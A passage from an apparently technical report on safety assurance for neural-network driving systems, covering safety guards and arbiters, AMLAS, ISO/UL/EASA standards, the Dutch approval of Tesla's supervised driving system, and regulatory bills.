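The guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects. Runs with a vehicle collision fell from about 14 to 10 out of 300, which could be chance. The figures for the network alone come from a public leaderboard, not the researchers' own runs, so part of any difference may come from how the two sets of runs were set up.

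The driving score hardly changed because the guard replaced collisions with delays. On familiar routes, the guard lowered the share completed cleanly from 93.3% to 92.3% and the driving score from 90.2 to 86.7. On a second benchmark, Bench2Drive, clean completions fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. A developer who judged the guard only on ordinary driving would probably remove it.

The guard is only partly independent of the network, because it uses the network's object detections, scene map and planned path as well as raw radar. With the radar, it can stop the car for an object the network has not recognised, such as a wall painted to look like open road. But if the network misses a red light, the guard misses it too, because radar does not show colour. Synergistic Simplex bars its safety layer from using network outputs of this kind for that reason.

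The guard can only limit commands, not plan a path. In one test, the network steered into the oncoming lane and the guard stopped the car there. The benchmark recorded a timeout, but on a real road a stationary car in the oncoming lane is a serious hazard.

### NVIDIA's two systems

A second complete driving system can propose its own path as well as reject the first system's. NVIDIA sells DRIVE AV, which uses an end-to-end model for ordinary driving and runs a "classical safety stack" in parallel. Mercedes-Benz uses DRIVE AV in the CLA. The end-to-end models belong to the Alpamayo family, and two models in that family produced the mismatches between stated and actual direction described earlier.

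NVIDIA has given two accounts of how the choice between the two systems is made. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026). In September, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described an arbitration layer that evaluates the paths from both systems in real time and selects one, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a promotional event report. The two accounts may describe one mechanism, but they would need different evidence. An assessor would ask whether confidence falls whenever the model is wrong in Huang's version, and whether the arbiter can recognise a dangerous path in Cragun's.

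The "classical" stack may itself use neural networks. NVIDIA describes its rule-based safety layer as deterministic, but that layer includes "world model perception". The perception module described in the company's safety report combines traditional signal processing with deep learning, and the software as a whole runs more than 20 neural networks at once. NVIDIA does not say whether the classical stack uses this module. If it does, the fallback also depends on neural networks, and an assessor would want to know whether they share training data or labels with Alpamayo.

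The CLA's record will provide little evidence of how the arbiter would perform in a driverless car. NVIDIA describes the CLA as Level 2, which means a human driver has to supervise it constantly and can correct the arbiter's wrong choices.

### The arbiter's problem

Suppose the end-to-end model plans to continue at 15 metres per second, while the classical system plans to brake hard for an object 40 metres ahead. Continuing could kill a fallen motorcyclist, but if the object is steam from a manhole, braking hard could cause a rear-end collision. The two planned paths don't show whether something solid is there, so the arbiter needs perception to choose between them.

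It could take the answer from one of the two systems. If it uses the end-to-end model's perception, it will approve a path through anything the model has missed. If it uses the classical system's perception, it will brake for every false obstacle that system detects, and the car's safety will depend on the classical detector. A third perception system could settle disagreements, but it would need its own evidence and may share the weaknesses of the other two.

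A model's confidence estimates can help with this problem only if they are reliable. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that models of this kind estimate their own uncertainty poorly when conditions differ from training. For example, a model may mistake a painted wall for open road and still assign high confidence to that result.

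When two systems disagree, always choosing the more cautious option works for braking, because braking too hard is usually safer for whatever is in front than braking too little. Steering options cannot be ranked this way. If one system plans to pass a cyclist on the left and the other on the right, neither path is more cautious, and averaging them would steer the vehicle into the cyclist.

Needless switching carries a risk too. Let p be the rate at which the end-to-end model proposes a dangerous path, m the share of those that the arbiter misses, s the rate at which it switches to the classical system, and q the chance that a switch leads to danger. Then

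risk = pm + sq

Suppose, using invented values, that p is 10⁻⁴ per hour and the arbiter misses 1% of dangerous paths (m = 0.01). The first term is then 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the arbiter switches once every ten hours and one switch in 10,000 ends badly, the second term is 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times as large. Road testing would take about three million hours to show that m is below 1%, the same as for failures shared by two channels.

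Waymo's validation layer faces the same problem in a milder form, because it has to judge only one path at a time. Waymo calls the layer independent and says it checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, but also describes it as "AI-based". In the company's December description, the module that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals, or on the same object list, it would also miss any pedestrian who is not on the list.

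### Does the safety layer have to be separate?

Kim and colleagues argue that a modular system is easier to assure for any robot that uses foundation models (large networks trained on broad data). They distinguish physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, from making sensible decisions and behaving in ways people find predictable. A filter on a robot arm's movements can prevent a collision but cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous. A language model might detect the danger but works too slowly to stop the arm. They therefore propose several specialised monitors outside the main model, a gate that can reject a plan, and a second gate that limits the final commands.

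The opposing view is that developers should train safety into the model itself. Its supporters can point out that training on human feedback has made language models considerably less likely to produce harmful output. Kim and colleagues accept that such training improves typical behaviour, but reply that when the model fails in an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops its decision from reaching the motors.

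That reply is convincing for physical limits, which a simple program can enforce whatever the model does. It is weaker for decisions that depend on what a scene means. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that monitors built from language models can also hallucinate and that they get worse under distribution shift. They argue from the gaps in existing methods and do not test their proposed architecture against a well-trained model that lacks the outer layers. They make a good case that training alone cannot give a guarantee, but a weaker one that outer layers can give a guarantee for anything beyond physical safety.

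Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, raise another objection to outer filters, that filtering does not improve the paths a network generates. They put the rules inside the planner instead. A language model suggests three to six rules for the current scene, and a logic program resolves conflicts between them, giving priority to emergencies. The result is one of nine actions, such as "yield", and one of six target speeds. Both feed into the network that generates the path.

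On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, the planned paths collided with other road users in 0.07% of cases, 22% less often than the original network's paths. On a subset with many turns, the reduction was 78%. These are not closed-loop results, because the recorded traffic cannot react to the car. The chosen action is passed to the network as learned numbers, which influence the path but do not determine it. The network may therefore plan a path that keeps the car moving even when the logic program has selected an emergency stop, so an assessor would want a separate check on the final command even in this system.

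## What do standards and regulators accept as evidence?

An assessor can check conventional software against ISO 26262 or DO-178C, which set out the methods a developer should have used. For a learned component, newer standards mostly require a safety case and leave the developer to argue that the evidence in it is enough.

### One claim in six stages

Suppose a developer claims that its car detects pedestrians in time to stop for them on mapped city streets at up to 50 km/h. The developer could use AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, to build the part of the safety case that covers the detector. Each of the method's six stages supplies a template for one piece of the argument, in the form of a diagram of claims, evidence and assumptions. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins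 and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on a hypothetical stop-sign detector.

The first stage turns the hazard into a requirement expressed without machine-learning scores. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and wet-road braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 31 metres to stop. If the camera can pick out a person from 40 metres, a detector running at ten frames a second gets about six frames before the car is 31 metres away. The requirement could be to find each pedestrian in at least three of those six frames. The evidence is the hazard analysis and this calculation. AMLAS assumes that the hazard analysis identified the right requirements, so doubt remains about any hazards the analysis missed.

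The wording of the requirement matters because a detector can miss the same object in several consecutive frames. Paterson and colleagues require their detector to find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. If the pedestrian detector had the same rate and its misses were independent, it would break the three-in-six rule for about one person in 12,000. If every miss lasted all six frames, it would break the rule for one person in 20.

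In the second stage, engineers translate the requirement into scores they can use to test a network. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well its boxes fit. Fit is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. Expert review and simulation provide evidence that the score captures the original requirement.

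A predicted box can fit a person closely and still give a poor distance estimate. For example, if a camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away appears 42.5 pixels high, with her feet 37.5 pixels below the horizon. If the predicted box ends 2 pixels above her feet, the fit is still 95%, but the distance calculated from the box's lower edge is 42.3 metres. That error is almost twice the 1.2 metres that Paterson and colleagues allow for stop signs. They propose to show that a box whose fit score is too low also exceeds the distance limit. A safety argument needs the converse, that every box with a passing score stays within the limit, which is false in this example.

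The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For completeness, Paterson and colleagues list six features, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each. That makes 1,728 combinations, though some cannot occur. By the rule of three, showing that the detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians in one combination requires testing it on 60 different pedestrians without a miss. Covering all combinations would require more than 100,000 pedestrians. These numbers do not include wheelchairs or unusual clothing.

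A developer can meet a requirement for balanced data while rare cases remain underrepresented. In one example, the data had to contain the same number of samples for each road sign, but some wildlife warnings were rare, so the developers merged them into a single class. A pedestrian data set that merged wheelchair users with everyone else would look balanced and still contain hardly any wheelchair users.

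In the fourth stage, developers train candidate networks, test them on internal data, and log the reasons for each decision. In the example, they start from a network used in an automated truck, reasoning that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. Nobody can interpret the network's weights, so an assessor cannot check which behaviours it retained from the truck. Choosing the best of many candidates also favours networks that happen to suit the internal test images.

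The fifth stage therefore uses fresh data that people outside the development team collect to try to make the network fail. Paterson and colleagues add DeepCert, a tool that finds how much simulated fog the network can tolerate on the verification images. In their illustration, the score drops below 0.90 once the fog level exceeds 0.5. An assessor would still have to find out what visibility a level of 0.5 corresponds to and whether real fog affects the network in the same way. Because the test set deliberately contains a larger share of hard cases than normal driving, the network's pass rate on it is not an estimate of its success rate on the road.

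The last stage of AMLAS has to show that the requirement still holds once the network runs in the car. Evidence can come from integration tests, including tests of how the tracker and monitors handle the network's errors. AMLAS does not cover tests of the complete vehicle, so it cannot show on its own how errors develop in the closed loop. It also covers only networks that developers train on labelled data before use. Paterson and colleagues had image classifiers in mind more than generative models, so a driving model that writes out its reasoning would need more than AMLAS.

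### What the standards ask of a learned component

ISO 21448 (2022), the companion standard on performance limits, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must show that the known hazardous scenarios carry an acceptable risk and argue that few unknown ones remain. Much of the evidence about unknown hazardous scenarios has to come from driving, and the rule of three limits what that driving can show.

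ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach and that of ISO 26262 to machine learning. It calls for data requirements, a safety argument for the learned component, and monitoring after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, has less international agreement behind it than a full standard. UL 4600, a US standard now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case for the whole driverless vehicle but does not prescribe particular methods or pass/fail criteria.

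The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning in 2024 and a formal rule proposal in November 2025. The guidance calls for control of the data and training, along with explanations, some for engineers and investigators and others for the crew. If a model's inner workings cannot be understood well enough, additional safeguards have to cover the remaining uncertainty.

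| Document | Is explainability required? | Does it limit the role of learned parts? | Do monitors count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | No | No fixed limit | Yes, as a way to reduce risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No, but it is one property to consider | No fixed limit | Yes, as part of the architecture |
| UL 4600 | No | No fixed limit | Yes, if the safety case justifies them |
| EASA proposals | Yes, to a degree that depends on the use | Yes, to assisting people or working with them | Yes, to offset remaining opacity |

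The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. The planned first edition covers only networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It builds on existing rules for aircraft systems, which can require less rigour for a function if an independent channel protects it. A conventional monitor could therefore also reduce the rigour required of a network under the new standard.

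The road standards allow an opaque neural network in a critical role if the rest of the safety argument is strong enough, which gives whoever assesses that argument a heavy responsibility. EASA's narrower scope, which keeps a person in charge, is easier to defend, but human oversight helps only if the person can notice an error in time.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

Europe uses type approval, in which an authority examines a system before it goes on sale. In the US, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet the rules (self-certification), and the regulator checks afterwards.

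On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and remains responsible. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, says in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appears to go beyond even planned amendments to UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance. RDW granted the approval under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, an exemption procedure, and it was at first valid only in the Netherlands.

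RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an 18-month assessment that used more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. RDW compared Teslas using the system with recent Teslas without it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. It also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. RDW says that after the approval, nearly 40,000 equipped cars drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

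This is much more scrutiny than self-certification involves, but the distances driven are short. At the US rates given earlier, 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) of driving would result in about 0.2 deaths and 12 injuries, so a record without deaths shows very little. A record without injuries would be stronger evidence, but RDW does not define "relevant", and the record reflects both the system and its drivers. At the same rates, the 1.8 million kilometres driven before approval would result in only about one injury, so RDW almost certainly had to rely on other measures of safety.

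The public doesn't know which measures RDW used. RDW told Reuters that publishing its reasoning and methods would reveal Tesla's trade secrets (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026, *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*). Emails that Reuters obtained show Tesla pressing for this confidentiality since late 2024. Tesla had also given several European regulators inflated safety figures from the United States. RDW denies relying on those figures and says the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. If so, American crash investigations are not direct evidence against the European version either.

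The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, which summarises another Reuters investigation, describes some of Tesla's own evidence. Tesla compared cars driven by its professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The engineers had driven at most hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted hard braking, horn use and indicator use instead. Seven researchers told Reuters that the data could not support a crash-rate comparison, and some called the substitutes poor indicators of danger. It is unclear how far these data overlap with the 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) that RDW cites, so outsiders cannot tell whether RDW's comparison had the same weakness.

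RDW also weakened its conclusion, from calling the system safer than other driver assistance because of its strict driver monitoring in the first announcement to calling it "at least as safe" in the later explanation. Neither statement shows that the system is safer than an attentive driver with ordinary emergency braking. ETSC argues in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence shows a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires.

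A safety claim depends heavily on its stated conditions, as a change since the approval shows. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the margin by which the software may exceed speed limits. In the pedestrian example, where detection starts at 40 metres, a car at 55 km/h (10% over a 50 km/h limit) could stop in 37 metres. At 75 km/h (50% over) it would need 65 metres, so it could not stop in time even if the detector worked perfectly.

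EU-wide approval needs votes from 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that 12 states had endorsed Tesla's FSD by late November. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says the vote could take place on 15 December. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* notes that authorisation would oblige the European Commission to propose matching changes to UN Regulation 171. Evidence that the public cannot see could then shape the rules for every manufacturer.

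### United Nations and American rules

For a narrow task, a regulator can specify the performance it wants and ignore how the software works. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, that is about 1.2 seconds. The formula assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds, and a test track can check the result whether or not the car uses a neural network.

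Nobody has a formula like this for driving in general. The UN's vehicle-rules forum therefore prepared a broader regulation on automated driving, with a vote planned for June 2026. The regulation combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, track and road tests, and in-service reports. The forum drafted one version for countries with type approval and another for countries with self-certification.

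The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the US Congress, would require manufacturers to submit detailed safety cases, strengthen NHTSA's authority and override conflicting state bans, but it would not change who is liable for a crash, according to the National Law Review. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the bill would apply to automation levels 3 to 5, so a supervised Level 2 system like Tesla's would be exempt.

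The bill has made little progress. A House subcommittee passed it 12 to 11 in February, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it. The bill is not in *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026), which lists the bills that the full House Energy and Commerce Committee approved on 21 May.

A similar provision for driverless trucks has more support. Despite its title, Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports only that a House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, by 62 votes to 2. The bill would require the manufacturer's safety case to show that the truck drives at least as safely as a human-driven one. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the safety case would also have to include a hazard analysis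 and the operational design domain, and show that the truck can detect vulnerable road users and recognise school buses. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write the detailed standard. Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported that in July the committee's chairman did not expect the full House to take up the bill before the August recess.

Supporters of this approach say that regulators have no better option yet. Marc Scribner, a policy analyst quoted in Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026), argues that people have not agreed on a suitable performance standard or how to test it. That is a fair reason to accept a safety case, but regulators will also find it hard to reject one without an agreed standard. The phrase "at least as safely as a human" has no definite meaning until someone decides which drivers,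 roads and injuries to compare.

### A persuasive document without real doubt

In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. They left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

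In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. Neural networks make this problem worse. An engineer who doubts a stopping formula can check it for mistakes, but doubts about a detector often can't be settled, and it is easy to write a confident justification instead. In the AMLAS example, the developers justify using training images from a different camera by calling its performance "comparable". That may be true, but the diagram doesn't require anyone to test it.

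One response is independent assessment, which UL 4600 requires. It is necessary, but the Nimrod safety case was accepted even though the project had an independent adviser. Assessors also need time, access and the freedom to refuse approval. In the Dutch case, Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill for five months of RDW's work, and RDW proposed a less detailed review, according to emails described by The News International. RDW says it treats all manufacturers objectively.

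Another approach is to record doubts in the safety argument itself. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to list "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, and to refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Against the pedestrian claim, an assessor could enter "the detector misses people in wheelchairs", and the developer would have to answer with test results. This makes known weaknesses harder to overlook, and merging pedestrians into one class would no longer hide them, but the method still depends on someone thinking of each defeater.

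Performance indicators tracked in service can reveal problems nobody anticipated. UL 4600 ties these indicators to claims in the safety case, so a bad reading shows that a particular claim is false. For the pedestrian claim, the indicator could be the share of pedestrians the car detects too late to stop comfortably. If the claimed rate is one in 12,000 and the true rate is one in 1,000, a fleet that passes 10,000 pedestrians a day would record about ten late detections on the first day instead of about one. Crash statistics would take far longer to show the difference.

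The car usually identifies a late detection by checking its log after it has detected the person. A person it never detects leaves no entry in the log, so the indicator misses the worst failures unless another sensor or a witness reports them. Outside reports can fill part of this gap. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send manufacturers a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the state considers these notices when deciding on permits. The Austin school district's reports on Waymo's cars provided the same kind of evidence.
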